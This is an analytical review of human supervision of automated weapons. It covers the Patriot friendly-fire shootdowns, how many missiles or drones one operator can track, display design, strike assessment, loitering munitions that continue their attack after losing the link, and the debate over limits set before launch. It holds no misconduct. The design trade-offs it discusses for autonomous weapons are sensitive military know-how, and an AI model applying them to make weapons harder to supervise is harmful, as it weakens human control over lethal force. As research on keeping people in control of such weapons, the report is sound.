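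The two shootdowns support different parts of this argument. The British inquiry described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, although their training had covered generic threats and not the threat from Iraq or how to spot false alarms. Better training might have made them suspect the alarm was false, but they would still have needed a data link to find out. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right that the director didn't intend to fire, a clear warning could have prevented the launch even with the same crew.

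Displays can therefore restore some control, but only if the crew knows how to use them. Puscas likewise holds that operators need both a usable interface and adequate training. A crew taught to trust the system without question would probably make little use of a display that showed reasons to doubt it.

Hawley does not think training is enough either. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, because people are so poor at watching a machine and stepping in at the right moment. He also criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. This is a problem of control as well as display, because an operator who can see that one track is doubtful needs a way to hold fire on it while the system continues to defend against the others.

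Much of this history comes from Hawley, who had warned the Army about automatic mode and had an interest in being proved right. But his *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994) addressed the subject nine years before the shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board separately criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training that taught operators to trust it.

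Crews also had little say in the design. Hawley, quoted in *Machine Failing*, recalls that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. *Machine Failing* blames a development process in which users test a system only when it is nearly finished, too late to change its basic design. This helps explain why known problems persisted, but earlier testing might still have missed the ghost tracks, which depended on several radars working close together.

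### Is the problem general?

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied four cases in detail: the Patriot shootdowns, Iran Air 655, the Malaysian airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and the Ukrainian airliner shot down in Iran in 2020. They conclude that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

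Their three conditions for real control are that operators understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them and can scrutinize the machine's output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all three. They did not know about the misclassifications found in tests, could not see the wider airspace and had little means of checking the symbol on their screen.

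The survey is good evidence that many countries have built systems that put operators in this position, since at least 89 armed forces use air defence systems. It is weaker evidence of how often supervision fails. Bode and Watts chose their four cases because aircraft had been shot down, and there is no count of how often operators stopped a mistaken attack. The causes of the shootdowns also differ, since the Vincennes crew trusted one another rather than the computer, which had the correct information.

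Bode and Watts also argue that decades of using these systems have made weak human control seem normal, and that this undermines efforts to legally require meaningful control. Their evidence here is more interpretive, because governments rarely state such a norm openly. But Hawley describes something similar inside the US military, where officials would claim "positive human control" over a system even if that meant little more than having someone at the console. Bode and Watts recommend strict training but warn that it is "not a panacea".

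### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley says that it effectively removed Patriot from combat, because crews often have no time to request permission before engaging a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction's effect on missile defence was never tested. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

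The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for a cockpit warning for every type of identification failure and for a check with a control authority after each take-off. By May 2004, the Ministry of Defence was carrying out the recommendations.

The US Army upgraded Patriot's software, adjusted its interfaces and added oversight of decisions to fire. It also put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught crews to query the system to confirm or reject a classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right.

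Other weaknesses remained when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army had not made training substantially longer, and routine transfers still moved operators away before they became proficient. In tests of Patriot software upgrades, incidents like those of 2003 still happened, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

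## In flight and after impact: supervising many missiles or drones at once

The Patriot crews in Iraq had to judge one suspicious track at a time. An operator with a dozen weapons in the air must first notice which one needs attention, and can't watch the others as closely while dealing with it.

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. Operators could not redirect earlier versions after launch, but this one reports its status by radio and accepts a new target in flight. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that the upgrade required a system of human control where none had existed. The missile is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose its targets, but its operators do much the same job as someone supervising several autonomous weapons. They monitor missiles that fly themselves and step in when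 circumstances change.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes an experimental display for supervising many missiles at once. The right-hand screen shows the missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for comparing the missiles' launch times, impact times and remaining fuel. The left-hand screen has a "decision matrix", which lists the missiles that can still be given a new target and the options for each. A chat box below the matrix shows general information, status reports from the missiles, and messages that require the operator to act or reply.

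Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested the display with 42 US Navy personnel, who supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. When an urgent target appeared, participants had to redirect a missile according to the rules of engagement and orders from their superiors. The researchers scored the speed and accuracy of these decisions. They also sent questions through the chat box, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a given time. They used response times to measure workload and correct answers to measure situation awareness.

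Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reported in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007) that participants could control up to 12 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain reported in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007) that participants did significantly worse with 16 on three objective measures of performance. The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range. Cummings and Guerlain also proposed a more general threshold, with performance dropping significantly once operators are busy more than 70% of the time.

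The results for situation awareness are less consistent. The 2007 paper reports that it fell with 16 missiles, but in her 2004 paper Cummings found no significant difference between levels of workload. She suggested that the questions might not have been sensitive enough, or that answering them might have made some participants lose track of the missiles.

Some evidence supported the second explanation. The researchers had told participants repeatedly that the chat box was their lowest priority, yet many answered every message before turning to an urgent target. Cummings classed participants as fixated on chat if they were still replying ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. Fixation was modestly associated with lower overall performance, with a correlation of −0.292, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Cummings called the analysis exploratory because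 she had not planned it beforehand.

An interface could hold back routine messages while the operator is redirecting a missile. Cummings cites office research by Czerwinski and colleagues in which delaying messages this way made them less disruptive. But on a weapon, software would have to identify which messages are routine. In the patrol example, a note that the village market had moved to today might look like general information, although it was the main reason to reject the plan.

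The display in these experiments was a research tool. Rigsbee and Fitzpatrick (2012) write in *User-Centered Design* that the interface of the Tomahawk control system the Navy used became less intuitive as engineers added functions.

### A formula for how many

Researchers working with ground robots proposed a simple estimate of how many vehicles one person can supervise, based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run by itself before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to that level.

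Number of vehicles = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a vehicle can run for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the result is:

90 ÷ 15 + 1 = 7 vehicles

The operator can attend to six other vehicles while the first runs by itself, and then returns to the first.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that this is too optimistic because vehicles often have to wait. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time. With 15 seconds of waiting for each interaction, the estimate falls to:

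90 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 4 vehicles

The 70% threshold gives a similar number. An operator with seven vehicles spends 7 × 15 = 105 seconds of each 105-second cycle attending to them and has no time to spare. Five vehicles would keep the operator busy 71% of the time and four 57%, so four is the most that stays under the threshold.

Cummings and Mitchell present their version as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person can manage, not a prediction. It assumes that the vehicles are alike and work independently. They could not measure the time an operator needs to recall what a vehicle was doing separately from the rest of the interaction. Waiting time also depends on the number of vehicles, since each added vehicle lengthens the queue for the others.

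The formula's most serious omission for weapons is that it uses averages and so doesn't account for several missiles needing attention at once. Suppose three missiles all send an alert at the same moment, 40 seconds before impact, and the operator needs 15 seconds for each. Even with no delay in the link, the operator would finish with the third after 45 seconds, which is five seconds too late. Yet the simple formula allows more than twice as many missiles. It also treats every interaction as successful, so an operator who approves each attack without checking it would have a very short interaction time and a very high capacity.

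### Problems the operator has not noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in a simulation in which each participant supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew themselves, and participants adjusted the plan when targets or threats changed. There were four versions of the display:

- a table of times for each drone;
- the same information as a coloured timeline;
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them;
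- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which participants had 30 seconds to veto.

Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. In the harder sessions, including all the waiting reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was smallest with automatic firing, but even then participants failed to notice some drones that needed attention.

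Participants did worst with the display that warned of upcoming busy periods. It drew their attention to future problems, so they spent their spare time trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing at that moment.

These percentages are rough. Only 12 people took part, three for each display, and the researchers inferred that someone had missed a problem when a drone needed help and the person did nothing. A participant who was silently deciding what to do might have counted as unaware. The result is still plausible, because common examples were drones left circling after participants forgot to fire and drones flying into threat areas with no attempt to turn them back.

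### The number depends on the job

Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise vary widely because the studies gave people different work. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed several of these studies and doubted that they could be meaningfully compared. The first four rows of the table come from their review, and the last comes from *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced operators.

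| What the operator does | Estimated number of vehicles |
|---|---|
| Redirects missiles that otherwise fly themselves | Up to 12 |
| Sets broad goals for munitions that find targets and divide them up among themselves | Up to 8, assuming automation that was not yet in service |
| Replans attacks on air defences | 5 |
| Approves or rejects attack plans that the drones propose | 4, a limit the designers chose after testing up to 8 |
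| Monitors drones for technical faults | Up to 15 |

The highest number applies to watching for faults, a job that involves no decisions about targets. Because that was only part of the work, the study treated control of the mission and payload as a separate question.

The evidence also conflicts on whether operators of several drones should approve each action or only veto it. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite experiments by Ruff and others in which approval led to better performance and awareness with up to four drones. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, however, drones spent less time waiting when they fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it. Automation bias can also make approval less effective, and in the study of proposed attack plans it led to more attacks on objects that were not targets.

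### One commander and a hundred robots

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme. The programme aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker studied the commander of one team's swarm during the programme's final field exercise.

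The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots on a three-dimensional map. The commander chose a "play", such as surrounding a building, and could adjust it slightly while software directed the individual robots.

The capacity formula shows why this was necessary. If each of 100 robots needed 15 seconds of individual attention, each would have to run alone for 99 × 15 = 1,485 seconds, or almost 25 minutes, between interactions. When one command directs 20 robots, the commander supervises five groups instead of 100 robots.

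Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that used readings from body-worn sensors and combined five components of workload into an overall score. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. They concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 robots in realistic conditions.

That conclusion is reasonable for deployment, but it does not extend to supervising 100 weapons. The workload figures are estimates, and the commander was a trained member of the team that developed the system. Completing a mission also does not show that the commander would have noticed one robot doing something wrong. Only a test with planted errors, like those used for plan displays, could show that.

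Military projects have continued to aim for similar numbers. In January 2025 Saab and the Swedish Armed Forces announced software intended to let soldiers control up to 100 drones at once. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many separate decisions the soldier has to make and how long each takes.

### Every unit, the group or only the exceptions

A display for many weapons has to leave something out. Designers can show the state of every unit, summarize the group, or show only the units that need attention.

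| Display | What it shows well | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit | Where each weapon is and what it is doing | The one that matters, among many that look normal |
| The group | Progress of the mission as a whole | A single weapon behaving differently from the rest |
| Exceptions only | Problems that the software recognizes | Problems that it doesn't recognize, and correct-looking mistakes |

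Showing every unit is the most complete option, but an operator who looked at each of 100 symbols for two seconds would need more than three minutes to check them all. Designers can shorten this by simplifying the symbols. Mersten, in *Airborne Battle Management System & Autonomous Operations UAV Autonomy MMIs*, describes a Navy requirement for a single icon that sums up each drone's condition, with details available on request. A more ambitious version added a prediction of the trend, which would help the operator see that a drone was getting worse before its icon changed. An icon for technical condition would not show that a weapon in perfect working order was following the wrong target, such as a bus.

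A group display suits an operator whose job is to manage the mission. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems. They concluded that existing displays would not meet the needs of future supervisors, who would monitor goals and tasks more than individual vehicles. They also warned against keeping old display formats out of habit after the job has changed.

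With weapons, one machine can cause serious harm while the group as a whole is doing well. Suppose 40 drones are searching an area, and the display marks the group's average position. If one drone strays by two kilometres, the mark moves by only 50 metres. A summary such as "39 of 40 inside the search area" is better, because it shows the operator that one has strayed. But it would not show that a drone inside the area had attacked the wrong vehicle.

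Displays that show only exceptions save the operator the most attention but depend most on the software's judgement. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) describe an unmanned boat with seaweed around its propeller. The software increases engine power to keep the boat on schedule, so its speed and position stay normal until the engine can no longer compensate. An operator who sees only departures from the schedule gets no warning before the failure. They recommend telling the operator that the software is compensating, how quickly the correction is growing and in which direction.

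A published reliability figure may not show how many problems the software misses. *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, which reports an experiment with pop-up alerts, defines reliability as the share of all cases in which the software correctly gives an alert or correctly stays silent. If 10 cases out of 100 are dangerous, software that never gives an alert is 90% reliable by this definition. Operators can tell from false alarms that the software makes mistakes, but nothing on the screen shows them when it misses a problem.

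A partial remedy is to give operators some unfiltered information as well. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a simulated search with four drones, in which one screen showed a map and a list of urgent and solved events, and the other showed live video from each drone. Participants could take a picture themselves if they thought a drone had missed a target. An operator can watch four video feeds but not 100. With a large group, the interface could instead show a few units chosen at random, including units that have raised no alert. Random checks would seldom catch a rare mistake in time, but over many missions they would show how often the software failed to flag one.

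An interface can also time its alerts according to what the operator has already seen. *Dynamic Operator Overload* describes a model that used eye movements to predict when an operator would fail to keep a drone out of a hazardous area. Alerts based on the model halved the rate of damage compared with no alerts. However, the software already had information about the hazards in that task, so the method addresses lapses of attention, not mistaken identifications.

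For autonomous weapons, the best interface is probably a group display with alerts, from which the operator can open a view of any single unit. Alerts about a proposed attack should always show the individual weapon and its target, because the operator can supervise a search by the whole group but has to judge the lawfulness of each attack separately.

### What the weapon can report about the strike

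Until impact, a weapon with a working link can report its position, faults, chosen target and camera images. The last image shows what it was about to hit. If the weapon carries its warhead into the target, the explosion usually destroys the camera, and the operator cannot tell from the lost signal whether the weapon hit, missed or failed to explode.

Another weapon can sometimes take the picture used to assess a strike. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* describes a test in which a missile launched from the destroyer USS Gridley used its camera to capture the kind of image that commanders use to judge damage. The missile sent the image to fleet headquarters by satellite, circled while waiting for instructions, and changed target in flight. The account comes from the manufacturer's announcement, so it shows that the functions worked in a demonstration but not how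 well an operator could judge damage from such an image.

A drone that fires a separate missile can stay to check the damage, but the operator still has to arrange this. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, a drone checked the damage only if the participant had scheduled the check in advance. An operator busy with other weapons may well skip this step because the attack appears to be over.

Assessment involves several questions, and a picture of a burning vehicle answers only some of them.

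| Question | What the weapon can report | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did it hit the intended object? | Last position, heading and image | An image taken after impact |
| Is the target out of action? | Usually nothing after the explosion | Later images, signals or observers |
| Was the object a valid target? | Its match with the target profile | A new identification from independent evidence |
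| Who else was harmed? | People its sensors detected before impact | Images of the surroundings and reports from the ground |

Smoke may hide the damage in the first images, and a building can look intact from above after an explosion inside it. People under a roof or rubble do not appear in an overhead image. "No civilian harm observed" may therefore mean only that the sensor could not detect any. A display should show the time and source of each image and keep "not assessed" separate from "no damage" and "no harm".

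### How a wrong assessment leads to the next attack

Mistaking a destroyed target for an intact one can cause an unnecessary second attack, possibly after rescuers have arrived. Suppose weapons attack 100 vehicles and destroy 80, and the first images show no visible damage on 24 of the 80 destroyed vehicles and 18 of the 20 surviving ones.

Destroyed vehicles that look intact: 80 × 0.30 = 24

Surviving vehicles that look intact: 20 × 0.90 = 18

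Share of intact-looking vehicles already destroyed: 24 ÷ (24 + 18) ≈ 57%

If the software automatically proposed another attack on every vehicle that looked intact, more than half of its proposals would be for vehicles already out of action. The other two surviving vehicles would look destroyed, so planners might remove them from the target list while they were still a threat. Waiting for the smoke to clear or using a second type of sensor would reduce both errors, but a surviving vehicle might drive away in the meantime.

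An assessment can also be right about the damage even if the target was misidentified. In the earlier example of 1,000 scanned objects, operators approved about 12 invalid targets and 8 valid ones. If all 20 attacks hit, a report limited to physical damage would record 20 successes. Commanders could then conclude that the target profile works and use the profile again over a larger area. If developers also added the 20 images to the training data as confirmed military trucks, the next version of the software would be trained on about 12 wrong labels.

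In a swarm, a misidentification could spread within minutes because the other weapons may choose their next targets from the same shared list. The person or software that assesses a strike therefore needs to identify the object again, preferably before seeing the weapon's label. If the new identification differs from the weapon's, the interface should alert the operator and hold further attacks based on the same profile until someone has found out why.

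## When the link fails: loitering munitions and drones that finish an attack alone

A supervisor's display is only as current as the last message from the weapon. Loitering munitions and small attack drones often lose contact because of distance, terrain or jamming (deliberate radio interference by an enemy), and some have no link at all.

A loitering munition is an expendable unmanned aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target, then hits it and explodes. In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts studied 24 types. Makers advertise most of them as weapons controlled over a two-way link by an operator who authorizes each strike and can call it off if circumstances change. Bode and Watts could not establish how good that control is in practice, because states and makers publish so little about it.

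Other drones have terminal autonomy, which means a person picks the target and software flies the last stretch. Such a drone isn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, but once the link fails, its operator can't see or stop it either.

### Three weapons compared

Israel Aerospace Industries began developing Harpy in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. Harpy flies to a chosen area, searches for radio frequencies that people specified beforehand, and homes in on a match. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) quotes the maker's description of it as a "Fire and Forget autonomous weapon". The maker later developed a data link for choosing targets remotely. It is unclear whether any force has used the autonomous mode in combat. The catalogue lists only one sensor for the original Harpy, a radio seeker, so the weapon could not send anyone a picture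 of the people near the radar.

Underdog, a module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, fits on to small drones that a pilot flies through video goggles. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a test against a moving car. The pilot placed a square cursor over the car, and a steady close-up appeared in the corner of the screen. He selected "pixel lock", the word "ENGAGE" appeared in a red banner, and the drone dived by itself. Twice he took back control just before impact. At one point the interface gave him the option to lock on to the van he was sitting in. The test took place in daylight, with a working link and only one target vehicle, so it doesn't show how often a pilot at the front could take back control.

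The US company Perennial Autonomy makes Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source as saying that Ukraine used more than 10,000 in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting. United24 Media, citing the German newspaper BILD, reports that the software highlights objects automatically and an operator approves the selected targets. But Rozouvan lists autonomous detection and engagement among Hornet's functions, so an operator may not approve every strike.

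| Weapon | What the operator sees | When the operator can abort | What happens on link loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | No published description of a live display | Never, if "fire and forget" is accurate | The attack goes ahead, because it needs no link |
| Underdog | Live video, a close-up of the object, cross-hairs and an "ENGAGE" banner | Until just before impact, if the link works | The drone continues to the locked target |
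| Hornet | Video with possible targets highlighted | No published limit; needs a working link | The drone continues to the chosen target |

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in an interview relayed by UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* that steep dives sometimes break Hornet's satellite connection. The operator may therefore lose the picture in the last seconds, when the target is closest and a mistake would be easiest to see.

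A pilot with a dependable link can call off an attack until shortly before impact, but if the link may fail, the pilot has to treat the lock on the target as final. NORDA's early modules could fly the last 400 metres alone, and by summer 2025 they could fly 2,000. At 20 metres a second, a speed assumed here for illustration, those distances take 20 and 100 seconds. The longer range therefore gives people five times as long to walk or drive into danger after the last moment when the pilot is sure of being able to see the target area.

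A second camera does not remove this risk. In 2025, a Ukrainian pilot and navigator checked their camera picture against a map, agreed on a building and released a Bumblebee, another drone with terminal autonomy. It lost its link on the way down and hit the building's outer wall, while a second drone filmed the result. If the second drone had shown civilians at the door after the link failed, the crew could not have called off the attack.

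### Makers' claims and other evidence

Published test results give little information about whether an operator can stop an attack, and they can differ widely even on how often a drone hits its target. According to Espreso, the German company Helsing reported that its HX-2 strike drones hit nearly 100% of their targets in tests with German and British forces in October 2025. Militarnyi, citing *WELT*, reports that a Ukrainian document lists five hits in 14 cases. A German defence ministry presentation, seen by Bloomberg and described in the Kyiv Post, reported that only 25% of the drones launched successfully in frontline tests and that the promised AI components were missing. The Defense Post reports that Helsing rejected those findings and considered it too early to judge the drone's performance at the front.

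These figures may all be accurate, because they come from different conditions and may count failures differently. Fourteen cases are too few for a reliable hit rate. For interface designers, the most useful evidence is the complaint in the Ukrainian document that unstable video and rigid touch controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres. A hit rate from a test with a clear picture would not reveal these problems.

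The evidence on weapons with no link comes mainly from wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation into a Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators found a camera and a small computer in the drones but no antenna for contacting an operator. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, where its software chooses a specific target, such as propane tanks.

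If the Ukrainian investigators are right, nobody could watch or abort the attack after launch. They could read the code and terrain images on the drone's computer, so they may have a better record of the attack than the people who launched it. This account comes from one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters saw was from two other drones. A live picture might not have saved anyone, since the crew may have meant to hit the petrol station.

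The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian case is weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports a drone developer's claim that ten drones cut their links in a test around mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim. The article points out that an attack without a link may leave few operator logs or videos, which makes it hard to check whether the attack was lawful.

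### Old data that look current

When messages stop arriving, a display may keep the last one on the screen. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), on a disaster-response robot, describes an interface that always shows the last image received, so that operators have the newest data. That image may still be old, however, and a frozen picture of an empty road looks the same as a live one.

Displays for other robots partly address this. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) describes one team's screen in a DARPA contest for robots that explore underground, which marked each robot's last received position. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes another team's display, which showed robots' current status and location whenever they were in communication range. *FleetScape* (2026), a simulated display for drone fleets, draws the uncertainty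 in each drone's position around its symbol and marks the signal as lost when the uncertainty exceeds one metre.

Position uncertainty in FleetScape never exceeds three metres, but it can grow far larger when an aircraft loses its link. If aircraft 2 in the patrol example sent its last report 40 seconds ago while flying at 25 metres a second, it could have flown another kilometre since then at that speed.

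25 × 40 = 1,000 metres

Forty seconds after the link fails, the aircraft could be anywhere within a kilometre of its last reported position, assuming it has not sped up. The radius was 500 metres after 20 seconds, so the area has quadrupled since then. A truck it was following at 50 kilometres an hour could be more than 550 metres further along the road.

The aircraft may also have stopped searching and started an attack. An honest display would show what the operator no longer knows.

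| Information | Misleading display | Honest display |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the last report | The last image, with no time | "Image 40 seconds old", with the picture visibly faded |
| Last confirmed state | "Searching" | "Searching when last heard from, at 07:12:20" |
| Possible present states | One symbol at the last position | A growing circle, and "may be searching, attacking or destroyed" |
| Whether an abort would arrive | A stop button that looks ready | "No link: stop command cannot reach the weapon" |

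A countdown can mislead in the same way. Suppose a weapon sends "30 seconds to impact", the message takes 1 second to arrive, and the operator receives nothing more for 12 seconds. If the link then recovers, a stop command takes 1 second to arrive and 2 to take effect.

30 − 1 − 12 − 1 − 2 = 14 seconds

The operator has 14 seconds to decide, but a frozen display would still show 30. The software could keep counting down from the last message, as long as it labels the result as an estimate, because the weapon may have changed course.

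If an operator presses stop and no confirmation comes back, either the command never arrived or the weapon carried it out and the confirmation was lost. The display should read "stop sent, not confirmed" until confirmation arrives, because an operator who sees only "stopped" may not warn people near the target.

### Continue, hold, return or disarm

The operator can't direct the weapon after the link fails, so someone has to choose its default behavior beforehand. The drawbacks in this table are partly inferred, because nobody has published a comparison of the four defaults in combat.

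| Default | Possible cost to civilians | Possible cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the attack | The weapon may hit people who arrived after the last report | It may hit friendly forces or a target that no longer matters |
| Hold and wait | An armed weapon stays overhead and may come down when its power runs out | The target may escape while the weapon waits |
| Return | An armed weapon may fly back over inhabited areas | The attack fails, and the weapon may endanger its own crew |
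| Disarm and come down | The aircraft may fall on someone, and its explosive remains a hazard | The user loses the weapon, and the enemy may recover it |

A drone that stops its attack when the link fails can leave soldiers under attack without a way to hit their target. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* quotes a Ukrainian soldier who hit a tank with a drone that finished the attack alone: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it". If a drone disarms, the user loses it and the enemy may be able to study it. Some of the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and investigators recovered them largely intact.

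Continuing an attack after the link fails is easiest to defend when a person has just seen the target and the weapon needs only seconds to reach it, and harder to defend when the weapon goes on searching alone. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly forces.

Designers have built several alternatives. FleetScape halts an autonomous drone and waits for the operator when the drone's position becomes too uncertain, unless the drone is already returning. That works for a lost position fix, but a drone that has lost its link can't receive the operator's answer. A developer quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a drone that can return home or fly on when it loses satellite navigation. If Harpy NG, a later version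 of Harpy, doesn't find its target, it can ditch in a designated area or attack a secondary target.

A weapon should never treat an operator's silence as approval. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that sends a request to strike a vehicle 15 seconds before the vehicle enters a residential area. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. On an unreliable link, the operator could also have refused and the reply been lost.

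A sensible design would change the weapon's default response to a lost link as the flight progresses. Before anyone has chosen a target, the weapon could hold briefly and then return or disarm. After a lock, it might continue the attack for a few seconds. The interface should show the current default beside the lock command, for example "If link fails: attack continues", because giving that command is the operator's last chance to take the default into account.

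### Whether limits set in advance are enough

Some experts believe that people can exercise enough control before launch, by testing the weapon and limiting its area, time and targets. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, makes this case in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He imagines a missile that uses AI to find enemy aircraft and can't be overruled after launch. As with existing radar-guided missiles, a commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, and Horowitz sees human judgement in both decisions. He thinks control before launch works best in "cleaner" surroundings, and considers an autonomous tank one of the hardest cases because it could meet so many targets and circumstances.

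In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work through the weapon's decisions in simulation, slowing down fast ones and speeding up slow ones, so that they could think carefully without time pressure. The medical comparison is imperfect because patients accept risks for themselves, whereas a commander accepts them on behalf of people near the target.

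*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) also favours command over continuous control. It starts from mission command, in which leaders set the aim, limits and acceptable risk, and trust subordinates to decide the rest. A human subordinate who came across an unexpected market would probably understand that the commander didn't want an attack there, but a weapon that only compares objects with a target profile would not. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

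Bode and Watts want people to assess each targeting decision as it happens. They argue that as loitering munitions fly farther and longer, people are less able to foresee where, when and against whom they will use force. According to Devitt, the ICRC likewise calls for effective supervision and timely deactivation. Bode and Watts also want limits on area and duration, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether such limits are enough by themselves.

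The answer depends partly on how quickly circumstances change. Suppose civilians arrive near a target at random. The chance that at least one arrives while nobody is supervising is:

1 − e^(−time unsupervised ÷ average time between arrivals)

With invented arrival rates, the results are:

| Place | Average time between arrivals | Time unsupervised | Chance of an arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside | 30 minutes | 20 seconds | 1% |
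| Roadside | 30 minutes | 100 seconds | 5% |
| Roadside | 30 minutes | 9 hours | Almost 100% |
| Open sea | 10 days | 9 hours | 4% |

In this example, a weapon operating alone for nine hours at sea poses slightly less risk than one doing so for 100 seconds beside a road. A time limit therefore does little to control risk unless the weapon's area of operation is also limited. The calculation leaves out mistakes about the target, which can happen however short the attack is.

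Limits set in advance would look sufficient if independent tests in realistic conditions found few false matches, if civilians rarely used anything resembling the target, and if the search area stayed empty for as long as the weapon was active. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, argues for certifying systems before the military awards a contract, so that the military knows where they are most likely to fail. Certification would help commanders set limits, but only for the conditions that testers covered.

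The case for live supervision would be stronger if records showed that operators regularly called off attacks for reasons nobody could have listed beforehand. The link would also have to work at the critical moment, and operators would have to notice problems in time. If they usually didn't, a live display would offer little protection, but limits set before launch would not necessarily be enough either. If neither live supervision nor prior limits are adequate, the remaining option is not to launch.

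On the available evidence, limits set before launch are plausible for a short final flight to a target that a person has just checked, or for a search in a place with almost no civilians. They are much harder to defend for hours of searching over roads or towns, where a market could open after launch, as in the patrol example.

### What soldiers asked for

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on US Army surveys of over 130 soldiers, most of them American, conducted between December 2023 and September 2024. The soldiers wanted evidence from before the mission, and they wanted the weapon to show its status, its conclusions and how it reached them. They also wanted control throughout an attack, especially emergency stops to prevent harm to civilians or friendly troops.

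Before deciding to use such a weapon, they wanted to know its success and failure rates on similar missions and how it had performed in independent tests under difficult conditions. They most valued direct experience with the weapon, then the accounts of soldiers who had used it.

In free-text answers, soldiers wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for civilians and friendly forces. But in a separate questionnaire about how confident the AI should be before they would act, their average answer was between 70% and 80%. Even if the AI were perfectly calibrated, one in five identifications made with 80% confidence would be wrong. Some of the questions concerned steps before firing, where a lower figure may be reasonable, and only 22 people answered the questionnaire.

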